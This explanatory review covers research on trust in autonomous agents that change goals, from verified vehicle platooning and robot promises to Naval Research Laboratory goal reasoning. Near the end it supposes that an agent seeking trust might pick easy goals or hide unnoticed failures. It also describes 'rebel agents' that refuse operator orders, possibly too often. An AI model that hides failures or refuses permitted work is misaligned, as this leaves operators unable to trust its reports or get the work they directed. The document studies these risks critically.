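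Seeing a labelled system also made people trust an unlabelled one less, although the unlabelled system hadn't changed. This would improve the calibration of trust if the labelled systems were better, but worsen it if good developers hadn't paid for labels.

These experiments don't show that a certificate persuades people better than a proof, because they used different labels, scenarios and samples. Tausch and colleagues compared the two in one experiment and found almost the same trust in each case, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Yet the proof was a much stronger assurance, because it covered whether FinBot gives correct results, while the certificate covered only standards and processes.

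Experience with a system may soon outweigh any label. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an experiment with 644 people, participants initially trusted a certified AI system for identifying bacterial infestations more than an uncertified one (3.53 versus 3.19). Once they had used the system, its reliability mattered most. Poor performance apparently disappointed people more when the system was certified, a backlash that the robo-advisor experiment did not find. This is a second-hand account, so it deserves less weight than the other results.

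### Students who could check what the computer had verified

The robo-advisor's clients could not compare the proof with what they wanted from an advisor. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied university students who could make that kind of comparison. They built a tool for students learning to write mathematical proofs. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, and a language model translates each step into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The tool then translates the Lean code back into ordinary language, so the student can see what the computer checked, and marks each verified step in green.

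The researchers watched 23 students use LeanSide in two-hour sessions and asked them to rate their confidence in each proof. When a student was unsure of a proof and the tool marked all of it as verified, their confidence did not rise immediately, but it rose substantially once they had checked that each translated step matched what they meant. One student who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 was merely surprised to see the proof pass. They became more confident after comparing the steps and reading a note that filled in the details of the step they had doubted.

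The students had good reason to check the translations, because experts found that the tool had mistranslated 22 of 117 incorrect steps and 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often it had silently corrected a small error, such as a missing matrix transpose, so Lean checked a different claim from the one the student had written. The students recognised 83% of the mistranslated steps, so the confidence they gained from checking was mostly justified.

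Even when the translation was faithful, Lean sometimes verified a step through a different argument from the one the student wanted. By reading comments in the Lean code, one student found that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0, and another found that the computer had justified a step using the proof's conclusion. Lean had made no error in either case.

Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know the code existed, but that reading it gave them no further information they needed. One said they trusted the tool more because they knew there was code behind it. This is some evidence that a proof can raise trust among people who can't read it, although nearly all of them had used the tool before and seen it find their mistakes.

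Guo and colleagues had no comparison group that used the tool without verification, so they can't show how much of the confidence came from the proofs. The students were also judging their own work in a subject they were studying, whereas a bank's client is handing a task to someone else's software. Still, a bank could offer a similar check by showing the client her own answers next to the proven limit on her portfolio. She could then see whether "low-risk" means the same thing in the specification as it does to her.

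## Vehicles and robots that rely on one another's intentions

A machine responds to an assurance as its program dictates, whereas a bank's client can ignore a proof she doesn't understand. Engineers who want one vehicle to rely on another can therefore read the code, rather than use a questionnaire, to find out how an assurance affects the first vehicle. They still have to work out when it should rely on the other.

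Relying on another vehicle is harder if that vehicle can change its goal. A car's sensors can measure the distance to the lorry ahead but can't detect whether the lorry is about to leave the motorway. The car needs information about the lorry's intentions and a reason to expect the lorry to act on them.

### A platoon run by programs with beliefs and goals

A vehicle platoon is a convoy in which a professional driver drives the front vehicle and the others follow automatically, about five metres apart. At that distance, each vehicle depends on the others not to move in or pull out unexpectedly. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, wrote software that makes these decisions and proved several things about it. A vehicle joins the middle of their platoon like this:

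1. It asks the leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle, X.
2. If the platoon isn't full, the leader tells X to open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. Once the gap is open, the leader sends its agreement to the joining vehicle.
4. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The software switches on automatic speed control and closes up on the vehicle ahead. When it is less than 20 metres away, it switches on automatic steering.
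6. The vehicle tells the leader that it has joined, and the leader tells X to close the gap.

The program that makes each vehicle's decisions stores explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "the leader has agreed", and messages or sensor readings can add new ones. A goal is something the program is trying to bring about, and an intention is a task it has taken on to achieve a goal.

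Developers write the program's plans in advance and attach conditions to each. For example, the program can start a lane change only if it has the goal of joining, believes the leader has agreed and doesn't yet believe it has changed lane. It keeps trying its plans until it believes it has joined. Because it stores its beliefs and goals in a readable form, a specification can refer to them.

### Exploring every choice the program can make

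A model checker examines every situation that its model of the surroundings allows. The checker used for the platoon, AJPF, runs the vehicle's actual decision program. Whenever information could arrive, it splits the run and follows each possibility. For example, it follows one branch in which the leader's agreement arrives and another in which it doesn't, then splits each again over the possible lane sensor readings. AJPF then checks whether the property holds in every branch.

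The number of branches grows quickly. If a program received five yes-or-no items at each of four steps, it could face 32⁴, or about a million, different sequences. Checking one vehicle's program took around 12 hours, and Kamali and colleagues considered checking a whole platoon this way infeasible.

One property they proved is that a vehicle never starts to join without believing that the leader has agreed:

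always [ G(join) → ( not D(change lane) unless B(leader agreed) ) ].

Here G(join) means that the vehicle has the goal of joining, D(change lane) that it starts the lane change, and B(leader agreed) that it believes the leader has agreed. The formula is a safety property. They also proved a liveness property: if a vehicle in the wrong lane asks to join and receives the leader's agreement, it eventually starts to change lane.

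The safety property is a narrow goal-selection guarantee. A vehicle can adopt the general goal of joining at any time, but the guarantee restricts when it can commit to moving over.

A similar guarantee applies when a vehicle in the platoon adopts the goal of leaving. It can ask to leave at any time, but it never switches off its automatic control unless it believes the leader has authorised it to go. Its neighbours therefore don't have to predict whether it will want to leave, because its new goal doesn't affect them until the leader has agreed.

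AJPF can't check timing, so the researchers used another tool, Uppaal. They modelled a leader and three other vehicles, replaced each decision program with a record of the messages it sends and receives, and added engineers' estimates of how long each manoeuvre takes, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. The checks took less than three seconds and showed that, in the model, joining always takes between 50 and 90 seconds and X has always opened the gap by the time a joining vehicle has agreement to join.

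Kamali and colleagues also proved that the results from the two tools can be combined. AJPF ignores deadlines when it checks the decisions, so a message that would arrive within three seconds on the road can arrive at any time in the model. The model therefore includes everything that could happen on the road and more, so if the program never does something in the model, it never does it on the road either. They did not verify the steering and speed control, leaving that to established control engineering methods.

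The verified program lacks two procedures that a real platoon would need when its radio messages are late. One keeps the platoon safe if it can recover from the delay, and the other breaks up the platoon if it can't. Adding them increased the number of possible states so much that AJPF could no longer verify any property. So the guarantees cover ordinary joining and leaving, but not cases where every vehicle must suddenly abandon the goal of staying together.

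### When a vehicle's belief is false

The guarantee about joining covers what a vehicle believes, but other vehicles need to know what it will do. If a radio fault or a forged message makes a vehicle falsely believe that the leader has agreed, it can start to join without breaking the guarantee. As with the survey drone, the proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the other assumptions hold, unauthorised attempts to join can be no more common than false beliefs that the leader has agreed. Engineers have to estimate how often those false beliefs occur by studying the radio link and its security, since AJPF takes incoming messages as given.

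A belief can also be true but out of date. If the leader agrees and then receives no message for long enough, it tells X to close the gap. A driver who changes lane after that steers into a shrinking space, even though the leader did agree. The property about beliefs doesn't cover timing, so preventing this depends on the timing design and on the driver, who can look before changing lane.

In a later version of the platoon, the programs can also reason about space. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, distinguish a vehicle's reservation, the stretch of road it needs to operate safely, from its claim. Before changing lane, a vehicle makes a claim, and it turns the claim into a reservation only once it has decided that the move is safe. Its decision then depends on the road as well as on the leader's message,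 but the vehicle still needs correct information about the road.

The platoon's leader also has to know that a vehicle asking to join is running the verified program. A vehicle with different software could send the same request and then ignore the reply. Certification, which was one of the researchers' aims, could help with this problem. They did not study whether the proofs made certifiers or drivers trust the platoon more.

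### Robots that announce what they will bring about

A joining vehicle does nothing until X opens the gap. This is safe but slow, and robots that share a workplace could save time by acting on what the others are about to do. In *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning*, Swoboda, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) let robots announce this as promises. A promise is a pair (l, t) stating that the fact l will be true at time t.

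They tried the idea in a simulated factory, where robots collect a raw material, pass it through two machines in turn and deliver the product, Xenonite, to a store. Each robot chooses its own goals, makes its own plans and can abandon a goal, and there is no central coordinator.

Suppose a robot called WALL-E starts the first machine at 100 seconds and promises that the output will be ready at 115 seconds (the times here are invented). Another robot, R2D2, has an empty container and could collect the output for delivery to the second machine. Without promises, R2D2 can't adopt this goal until the output is ready. With promises, it can adopt the goal early if

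time when all the goal's conditions will hold ≤ current time + look-ahead.

With a look-ahead of 20 seconds, R2D2 adopts the goal immediately, because 115 is less than 120. Its planning software treats "the output is ready at 115" as a future fact and plans around it. If the drive takes 10 seconds, R2D2 arrives at 110, waits five seconds and collects the material at 115. Without the promise, it would have set off at 115 and arrived at 125, so the promise brings the delivery forward by 10 seconds. R2D2 also reserves the next turn at the machine, which stops a third robot from planning to use it at the same time.

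R2D2 relies on the promise only when it adopts the goal, makes its plan and drives to the machine. Before it collects anything, it checks that the output is ready, so a false promise can waste its time but can't make it collect material that isn't there. The platoon's program has no comparable check on the leader's agreement before it starts a lane change, so a false belief is more dangerous there.

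Swoboda and colleagues simulated three robots filling and storing five containers, five times with promises and five times without. The task took 303 seconds without promises and an average of 284.4 seconds with them, about 6% less. The times with promises varied by only about half a second. This is good evidence that promises work in this simulated factory, but the scenario was simple and the researchers left trials with real robots for later.

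### When the promising robot drops its goal

If WALL-E's goal fails, the system deletes WALL-E's promise from the information the robots share. Robots that have not yet acted on the promise then choose their goals without it. But if R2D2 is already at the machine, waiting to collect, it keeps waiting until a time limit expires, then abandons its goal and chooses another.

Swoboda and colleagues lengthened these time limits because a robot that acts on a promise may have to wait longer than usual. The longer limits keep it from giving up on a promise that is only slightly late, but they also make it lose more time when a promise is broken. Two robots can't end up waiting for each other's promises, because a robot makes a promise only when it starts to carry out a goal.

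Whether R2D2 should rely on a promise from WALL-E depends on how often WALL-E keeps its promises. The delegation rule from Abbass and colleagues' trust game applies, with time saved as the gain and time wasted as the loss. If R2D2 stands to save 10 seconds or waste 60, it should rely on WALL-E only if WALL-E keeps more than about 86% of its promises. The robots don't make this calculation. Their rule for adopting goals treats every promise as true, regardless of which robot made it or how many promises that robot has broken. This is reasonable in a fixed team whose members share an overall goal and rarely fail, but with less reliable partners the rule would build overtrust into the program.

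The reported evaluation measured how much time promises save but included no trials in which robots broke them, so it doesn't show how quickly the benefit would disappear if they did. A promise is also not a behavioural guarantee, because nothing prevents WALL-E from abandoning the goal that the promise depends on. Engineers could make it one by adding a rule like the platoon's rule about leaving, so that a robot could drop a promised goal only after a fault or with the agreement of the robots that had planned around it.

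### Trust as a probability

To use a rule like the 86% threshold, a robot needs to estimate how likely its partner is to do what the robot needs, taking into account the chance that the partner will want to do something else. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) presents a logic that can express such estimates.

They explain it with a game between Alice, who has $10, and Bob, who has $5. If Alice gives Bob her money to invest, he turns the combined $15 into $40. He then either shares it, so that each has $20, or keeps it all.

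Bob may have the goal of a long-term investor or an opportunist. Alice can't see which, and considers them equally likely. In this model a goal is a lasting attitude, while an intention is a committed plan, such as sharing the money. Bob intends to share the money if he is an investor and believes strongly enough that Alice is an active investor too. Otherwise he intends to keep it.

The logic separates Alice's trust in Bob's ability, which Huang and colleagues call competence trust, from her trust in his willingness, which they call disposition trust. In words, one of its formulas is "Alice trusts Bob, with probability at least q, to be willing to share". In simplified symbols, this is true if

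Σₕ b(h) × minᵢ P(share | h, i) ≥ q.

Each h is a possible history of the game that fits what Alice has seen, including a possible goal for Bob, and b(h) is the probability she assigns to that history. Each i is an intention that Bob might adopt after that history. The formula takes the worst intention for Alice in each history and averages the results, weighted by b(h).

After Alice has invested, Bob will share if he is an investor and won't if he is an opportunist. Alice's disposition trust is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Her competence trust is 1, because she calculates it using the best intention Bob could legally adopt, and he could share the money whichever goal he has.

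Suppose WALL-E starts the machine 90% of the time when it tries, but might decide to recharge its battery instead. R2D2's disposition trust in WALL-E is then 0, because the formula uses the worst intention available. An execution guarantee that raised the success rate to 99.9% would leave disposition trust at 0, but a goal-selection guarantee that ruled out recharging would raise it to 0.9.

This depends on taking the worst case, which ignores how unlikely the bad intention may be. If R2D2 thought that WALL-E would decide to recharge only 1% of the time, a trust of 0 would be far too low. Weighting each intention by its probability would give 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, and the execution guarantee would raise that to about 0.99. So an execution guarantee can justify much more trust when a change of goal is possible but rare, but very little when it is likely.

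Huang and colleagues discuss a weighted version for a different reason. Their formula uses the intentions that Bob might really adopt, which Alice can't normally observe. Alice estimates that an investor would share three times in four, so the weighted version would put her trust at ½ × ¾, or 3/8. This value fits the definition of trust as an attitude better than ½ does, because it depends only on what Alice believes. The value of ½ combines her beliefs about Bob's goal with a fact about how he behaves.

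Relying on Bob can also make him more reliable. Before Alice invests, Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she is an active investor. An active Alice would invest 90% of the time and a passive one 30% of the time, so once she has invested, his estimate rises to

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7,

or about 86%. As an investor, Bob shares only if this estimate is above 70%, so her decision to rely on him takes him past his threshold. A robot that chose its goals in this way would be more trustworthy to partners who had already relied on it, and past observations of how it treated strangers would underestimate it.

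The trust formula covers a change of intention now, but everyone's goals and intentions stay fixed afterwards, so a value of ½ on its own doesn't show whether Bob will change his mind later. The logic has another operator for stating that something holds whichever goals Bob might switch to, and a user can combine it with the trust formula.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can evaluate every formula in this logic, even if the formulas are limited to the beliefs of a single agent. The problem is undecidable because beliefs and goals can depend on the whole history of events, which has no maximum length.

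They found restricted versions that computers can handle. One removes "always" and "until", so a computer has to look only a limited number of steps ahead, although the time needed can still grow exponentially. Another can express long-run statements about trust, but it assumes that agents' goals and intentions don't depend on their beliefs, which would exclude Bob. A third is fast but covers only trust that amounts to near-certainty. They had not yet built a checking tool. The user would also have to supply the initial probabilities, and the results can be no better calibrated than those probabilities.

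### Publishing limits instead of plans

Two machines from different makers may keep their goals private or expect to change them often. Instead of sharing goals, they can agree on limits that each will respect whatever it is trying to do. In *Strategy Templates*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck describe a way to compute such limits automatically. Their method is related to those that generate whole controllers from temporal logic.

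A strategy template is a short set of rules that describes many acceptable strategies at once. Imagine two warehouse robots, A and B, that share a narrow aisle. The template for A could contain three kinds of rule:

- A never makes certain moves, such as entering the aisle while B is inside.
- A makes certain other moves only a finite number of times, so that it eventually stops using B's charging point, for example.
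- If A keeps returning to a certain place, it keeps making one of a given group of moves there. At the entrance to the aisle, this could mean letting B through again and again.

Robot A can choose any strategy that follows its template, and B can do the same with its own. Write T for a robot's template. The contract for A is then

T(A) and [ T(B) → A's goal ].

Under its contract, A must follow its template whatever B does, and must achieve its goal as long as B follows B's template. The robots' software sets these contracts through repeated negotiation. Each robot works out what it needs, and the templates become stricter until both robots can meet their contracts. The robots need a shared map of the moves each can make, but they don't directly share their goals or chosen strategies.

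Whether a contract exists can depend on the robots' attitudes to each other. Anand and colleagues consider both co-operative players and self-interested ones, who put their own goals first and would then prefer the others to fail. In one small example, one player must keep returning to one location, and the other must settle permanently within a pair of locations that includes it. No contract exists if the players are self-interested, but if they co-operate, the negotiation finds templates that satisfy both.

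Templates also let a robot change its goal without telling its partners. When A gets a new goal, its software combines the template for that goal with its existing template and checks that every location still has a permitted move. This check is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the map. If it succeeds, A can pursue the new goal and B can keep relying on A as before.

The check can fail, for example if the new goal requires A to stop making a move that the old template requires it to keep making. The software then has to compute a new template, and A may have to negotiate with B again. In tests on more than 200 benchmark games, combining templates usually caused no conflict. The games are abstract puzzles used to compare such software, so it is unclear how often the goals of real robots would conflict.

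A template protects B only against the goal changes it covers. If B needs regular deliveries from A, the template has to require A to keep delivering. If it only kept A out of the aisle, A could stop delivering without violating it, just as the survey drone went off to photograph a fire without crossing its boundary.

B may also have trouble telling whether A is following the template. It can detect immediately when A enters the aisle against the rules, but a rule that A must keep letting B through is a liveness property, so B can't prove a violation however long it waits. WALL-E's promises avoid this problem because each specifies a time, and adding deadlines to the template would avoid it for B.

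## A robot team that chooses its own goals within proven limits

The Situated Decision Process, an architecture from the US Naval Research Laboratory, uses one program to choose goals for a whole team of drones and ground vehicles, whereas the factory robots that exchange promises each choose their own. The laboratory designed it for disaster relief, where responders need to find survivors, damaged roads and local officials quickly and an operator can't steer every vehicle. It is the basis of the 2018 claim that guarantees on how agents pursue their goals will affect how others trust them.

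### One survey, from the operator to a vehicle

In the laboratory's simulated scenario, two vehicles search an airport and two office buildings for a local official and set up a communications link with him. The operator sends in goals and constraints, as Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, explains. A component called the Mission Manager consults a network of possible goals, which an expert wrote in advance, and takes the airport survey through the steps of a "goal lifecycle":

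1. **Formulate:** it creates the goal of surveying the airport and attaches constraints, such as a deadline.
2. **Select:** it chooses the airport over the office buildings, after checking that the team has the resources.
3. **Expand:** it generates several plans, such as sending one vehicle at normal speed or two at high speed, and predicts how each would progress.
4. **Commit:** it picks one of these plans.
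5. **Dispatch:** it sends the plan out and sets the bounds by which it will judge progress.

The Coordination Manager turns the plan's schedule into commands, and the Team Executive assigns each command to a vehicle. The vehicle feeds the command into a finite state automaton. This program is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as "surveying" or "landing", and changes state according to its inputs. "Health sensors" check conditions such as fuel, and if the fuel is too low, the automaton switches to a contingency behaviour, such as landing or returning to base.

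A goal can also move backwards through the lifecycle. If the survey runs into trouble, the Mission Manager can repair the plan, make a new one, postpone the goal, replace it or drop it. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) described an early version of the lifecycle in which an agent can drop a goal at any point after formulating it.

Roberts and colleagues store each goal's constraints with the goal. Some are hard constraints, which the agent must always satisfy, such as staying inside a certain area. If the agent drops a goal, it presumably drops the goal's constraints too. So a limit that should outlast the survey, such as keeping out of a military range, has to apply to every goal or be part of the vehicle's automaton.

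### Generating the automaton from a formula

Engineers don't write the automaton by hand. Software generates it from a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for describing what happens over time. The formula has this form, where e stands for the environment and s for the system, meaning the vehicle:

(Iₑ ∧ □Tₑ ∧ □◇Gₑ) → (Iₛ ∧ □Tₛ ∧ □◇Gₛ)

- I describes the start.
- T limits what can happen from one step to the next. The operator □ means "always", so □T means that the limit applies at every step.
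- G is a recurring goal. The operator ◇ means "eventually", so □◇G means that, however long the vehicle has been running, G will be true again at some point.
- ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

The environment is everything the vehicle senses but doesn't control. The left side of the formula contains the assumptions and the right side contains the specification, so the whole formula is a guarantee in the usual if-then form.

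Suppose a survey drone reads its fuel sensor at each step and then either surveys or lands to refuel. Its engineers assume that

- the fuel is not low at the start: ¬low (¬ means "not");
- the reading after a landing is not low: □(land → ○¬low), where ○ means "at the next step".

They require that

- the drone starts by surveying: survey;
- it lands whenever the reading is low: □(low → land);
- it always returns to surveying: □◇survey.

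The software treats this as a game in which an opponent chooses the sensor readings, within the assumptions. It searches for a strategy that satisfies the requirements whatever the opponent does. Here the drone can win by surveying when the reading is fine and landing when it is low. That strategy becomes the automaton, and the search method guarantees that the automaton satisfies the formula.

Without the assumption about refuelling, the opponent could keep the reading low forever. The drone would then have to stay on the ground and could never return to surveying, so no automaton would satisfy the formula.

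Aha writes that the work of generating an automaton grows with the square of the number of goals, which makes the method impractical for large teams. Ten times as many goals would mean about 100 times as much work. The number of possible states is probably a bigger obstacle, since it can double with every yes-or-no fact in the formula. One version of the architecture makes each formula smaller by assigning missions to vehicles before it generates their automata.

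### When the fuel pump fails

If the pump at the base breaks, the reading stays low after the drone lands. The assumption about refuelling is then false, which makes the left side of the formula false. An if-then statement with a false "if" part is true whether or not its "then" part is true, so the drone could take off with an almost empty tank and still satisfy the formula. The automaton might not even contain an instruction for this situation, because the software only had to cover readings that the assumptions allow.

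The engineers could protect the drone better by replacing the assumption about refuelling with a weaker one, □◇¬low, which means that the reading will always return to normal eventually. A low reading after a landing no longer breaks the assumption, because the next attempt to refuel might work. The automaton therefore has to keep the drone on the ground for as long as the reading stays low. If the pump never works again, the drone will stay on the ground and won't finish its survey.

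The original assumption is a safety property, so any failure happens at a definite moment, after which the formula places no further limits on the drone. The weaker assumption is a liveness property, which has no definite moment of failure, so the drone can never determine that it is free of the rule about low fuel.

The guarantee also depends on the sensor. If the sensor is stuck on a normal reading, the automaton will keep the drone surveying until it runs out of fuel, just as a vehicle in the platoon could change lane because of a false belief. The automaton only switches on the landing behaviour, so a safe landing also depends on the drone's flight software.

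### Losing the survey with every guarantee intact

A vehicle's automaton receives its command as an input, much as it receives a fuel reading. In the proof, the Mission Manager is therefore part of the environment. The vehicle pursues whatever goal the Mission Manager chooses, within the proven limits, and the proof doesn't cover whether the choice is good.

Suppose the airport survey is going slowly, and the Mission Manager drops it to survey an office building instead. The vehicles fly there and refuel whenever they need to, as their automata require. Every guarantee still holds, even though the official is at the airport and the vehicles are no longer searching there.

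The proof covers much of what matters to people who live under the flight path, as the drone's proof did for the range commander. The operator needs the airport searched, which depends on the Mission Manager, and the architecture includes no comparable proof about the search.

Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that an agent's goal changes will match its operator's intentions, even when the agent acts alone.

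No measurement of trust supported the 2018 claim. The laboratory does have some evidence of how people respond to another of its goal-changing agents, the Tactical Battle Manager, which flies uncrewed wingmen in simulated long-range air combat. The agent changes its goal when the human pilot orders it to, when it expects its plan to fail or when it finds a better target. In 200 simulated battles against a rival agent designed with the help of former fighter pilots, it won 165 and lost 5.

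Fighter pilots also led teams of one to three of these wingmen in a simulator. Aha reports that the pilots' assessment was generally positive, and that they found the wingmen reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions. Aha doesn't mention any proof about the agent's behaviour, so the pilots probably approved of it because of how it performed. This suggests that people don't always need a formal guarantee to welcome an agent that changes its goals, at least in a simulator, where a bad choice can't kill anyone.

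### How an agent comes to change its goal

An earlier model from the same group, goal-driven autonomy, describes how an unexpected event can lead to a new goal. The agent compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect, tries to explain any difference, creates a goal in response and decides which goals to pursue next.

The laboratory tested this on a small underwater vehicle that had to survey an area and return to its launch point. During the survey, the researchers simulated a surface vessel passing nearby. The vehicle was supposed to continue if it detected only engine noise. If it detected sonar pings, which suggested that the vessel was hunting for it, it was supposed to retreat to a safe point and resume the survey once the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in Chesapeake Bay, half of them with a hostile vessel.

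These results are encouraging, but 25 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%. The researchers had also decided in advance that pings should lead to a retreat, so the trials tested whether the vehicle could apply their rule, not whether it would choose well in a situation nobody had foreseen.

The agent also can't respond to a problem it has no information about. In one test, the low-level software estimated the vehicle's motion incorrectly and the vehicle went far off course, but the software didn't report this to the goal-reasoning agent.

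To reduce the need for hand-written rules, the group built an agent called M-ARTUE that weighs up general motives. The social motive favours goals from the operator, the exploration motive favours visiting new places, and the opportunity motive favours saving resources and keeping options open. Each motive m has an urgency uₘ, which changes over time, and the agent rates how well each goal g serves that motive, fₘ(g). It then picks the goal with the highest score:

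score(g) = Σₘ uₘ × fₘ(g).

In an invented example that leaves out the opportunity motive, the operator's survey rates 1 for the social motive and 0.2 for exploration, and an unmapped valley rates 0 and 0.8. At first the social motive has an urgency of 0.2 and exploration has 0.9, so the valley scores 0.72 and the survey 0.38, and the team chooses the valley. The social motive becomes more urgent while the operator's goals remain unfinished, and exploration becomes less urgent. Once their urgencies reach 0.9 and 0.2, the survey scores 0.94 and the valley 0.16, so the team chooses the survey.

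M-ARTUE did about as well as an agent with hand-written rules in a simulation of Mars rovers. But an operator who saw it head for the valley might reasonably think it had abandoned her survey, when it had only postponed it. To guarantee that it did the survey first, engineers would have to limit the urgencies so that exploration could never outweigh the social motive.

### Setting a limit on how far a survey can fall behind

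Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM) is the version of the Situated Decision Process that assigns missions before generating automata. It measures the uncertainty remaining in a survey by the length of the search pattern the vehicles have yet to cover. Each survey goal limits how much uncertainty may remain at each point in time.

Suppose a drone has to fly a 12-kilometre pattern and may have no more than 1 kilometre left after 25 minutes (these figures are invented). At its planned speed of 10 metres per second, it would finish in 20 minutes. A headwind slows it to 7 metres per second, so after 10 minutes it has 7.8 kilometres left instead of 6. At that speed it would have 1.5 kilometres left after 25 minutes, which would break the limit. GRIM can predict this and respond early, for example by sending a second drone. If the second drone started immediately and both flew at 7 metres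 per second, they would finish about 19 minutes after the first drone started.

When GRIM predicts a problem like this, it evaluates the goal. If the survey is complete or has already broken one of its constraints, GRIM drops the goal. Otherwise, it tries to adjust the plan or the goal.

These rules are close to a goal-selection guarantee, because a monitor could check the conditions they set for GRIM to drop a survey. But slow progress alone can break a constraint, so the operator can lose the survey because the vehicles performed badly. The rules would help her understand why, and perhaps plan for it.

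The researchers also ran an ablation study, in which they disabled GRIM's strategies for resolving problems. They found that these strategies improved GRIM's performance and let it complete more goals in uncertain and changing conditions. So an operator who removed all of GRIM's freedom to adjust might get a more predictable team that finished fewer surveys.

The study used simulated vehicles. GRIM's measure of uncertainty is also crude, because it would fall to zero even if a drone flew the whole pattern with a broken camera. Aha suggests measuring the area the sensors have covered instead.

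### Checking the choice of goals as well as the plan

*GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses verification in choosing goals. The system was designed for an underwater vehicle that surveys several areas and then travels to a recovery point. Like the platoon's engineers, the designers used a model checker, but they also used it for planning. The checker searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the mission, and the vehicle adopts that sequence.

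The system measures goal rewards and energy use in the same unit and looks for the plan with the highest total reward after subtracting energy use. Bride and colleagues set the reward for reaching the recovery point far above the combined rewards for surveying, so the vehicle will skip surveys if that is necessary to get back. An operator can also mark some locations as critical, and every plan must then visit them. This is a goal-selection guarantee, since the planner can't drop those locations to save energy. If the vehicle doesn't have enough energy to reach them all, however, no plan exists, so someone must decide in advance what it should do in that case.

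The checker can also detect conflicting goals. In one example, the vehicle had to surface to report by satellite but also avoid a hostile ship nearby. The checker found no way to do both until the researchers gave the vehicle the option of moving away before surfacing.

They then proved that their example model never produces a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery or surfaces within three distance units of a hostile vessel. All three properties concern how the vehicle pursues its goals, so it can still drop a survey without violating any of them.

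In a simulation with three survey areas, a strong current made the first survey use 23,284 units of energy instead of the expected 14,400, which left too little to survey both of the other areas. The system dropped the less rewarding one, surveyed the other and went to the recovery point. An operator who knew the rewards and the remaining energy could have predicted this choice, which makes it easier to trust than a choice based on reasons she can't inspect.

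The simulation also exposed a limit of the battery proof. The proof relies on the model's estimate of energy use, and the first survey used 62% more energy than estimated. A stronger current could have drained the battery partway through a plan that the checker had approved.

Checking also becomes slow as the mission grows. On the kind of chip the vehicle uses, planning the order of the surveys and where to enter and leave each area took 0.14 seconds for two areas, 3.2 seconds for three and 291 seconds for five. At its cruising speed of 5.4 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would travel about 440 metres while waiting for the five-area plan.

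For faster vehicles, Bride and colleagues suggest letting an unverified planner propose plans and using the checker only to accept or reject them. This is quicker because the checker follows only one sequence of actions at a time. The accepted plans have the same guarantees as the checker's own, although they may not be the best available. In either case, the guarantees cover only the high-level plan, not its translation into rudder movements. Bride and colleagues present the system as a way to make plans more trustworthy, but did not test whether it changes anyone's trust.

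### Showing the operator goals and reasons

A display of the agent's goal and its reasons is a soft assurance, which can help even without any proof of how the agent chooses. The Naval Research Laboratory's group worked on such a display for a simulated ground robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes how this robot works out what the squad is doing and chooses a goal to match.

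The robot uses what it observes and overhears, such as a shout of "Incoming mortar", to infer its teammates' actions. It compares these actions with a library of known plans and takes the closest match as the squad's plan. For example, if the soldiers begin to retreat, the robot can infer that they have noticed a threat, and it can retreat too. But the closest match may be wrong, especially if the squad does something that isn't in the library.

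The display is designed to show three levels of information: the robot's current state and goal, its reasons, and its predictions. If the robot has mistaken a detour for a retreat, a soldier could notice the error from the robot's stated reason before it leaves the squad behind.

Aha cites a 2017 study by Selkowicz, Lakhmani and Chen, who reported that displaying a goal-reasoning agent's models and reasoning can increase operators' awareness of the situation and their trust in its decisions. This is more direct evidence about trust than the laboratory offers for its guarantees on pursuit. To find out whether the agent deserves the extra trust, researchers would need to include cases in which the robot misreads the squad and check whether trust falls.

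### An agent that estimates how much people trust it

The group also gave agents an "inverse trust" measure for estimating whether their own behaviour is raising or lowering a teammate's trust. An agent can't observe many of the things that affect a person's trust, such as their experience with other robots. It relies on what it can observe, such as its own performance, which earlier research had found to be among the strongest influences on trust. If it estimates that its behaviour is lowering the teammate's trust, it tries behaving differently.

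In early tests in limited simulations, agents adapted in this way using indirect feedback, and explicit feedback from the operator helped further. However, these agents had fixed goals. The researchers hoped to give M-ARTUE a motive to gain trust, so that it would consider trust when choosing its goals, but as of 2018 they had not combined inverse trust with goal reasoning.

That combination could improve the agent's behaviour, or only how its behaviour looks to the operator. The measure estimates how much the operator trusts the agent, although the researchers describe it as an estimate of the agent's trustworthiness. An agent that chose goals to gain trust might finish the operator's survey because she would be disappointed if it didn't. It might also choose easy goals it was sure to complete, or avoid reporting a failure she hadn't noticed. Its designers would need to measure separately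 how well it served her, to check that its trustworthiness was rising along with her trust.

### Agents that refuse a goal

An agent can also change its goal openly, by refusing the one it is given. The group calls such agents "rebel agents". One might refuse because it has information the operator lacks, because the order conflicts with its ethical rules, or because it judges itself badly suited to the task. For example, an operator might order a drone to keep surveying the airport when its sensors have detected a storm she doesn't know about. The drone could object, explain why and suggest surveying an office building instead.

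The group expects that an operator may lose trust in a drone that won't follow orders, or gain trust in one that objects for good reasons. Both seem plausible, but the group had only planned experiments and had no results to report. The effect may also differ between functions. After a justified refusal, an operator might trust the drone more to judge the weather and less to finish whatever she assigns it.

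Refusals are hard to learn from, because an operator who accepts one usually never finds out whether the order would have worked. If the drone goes to the office building, she doesn't learn whether it could have survived the flight over the airport. She might keep trusting a drone that refuses far too often, unless someone later compares its reasons with weather records or with flights by other drones.

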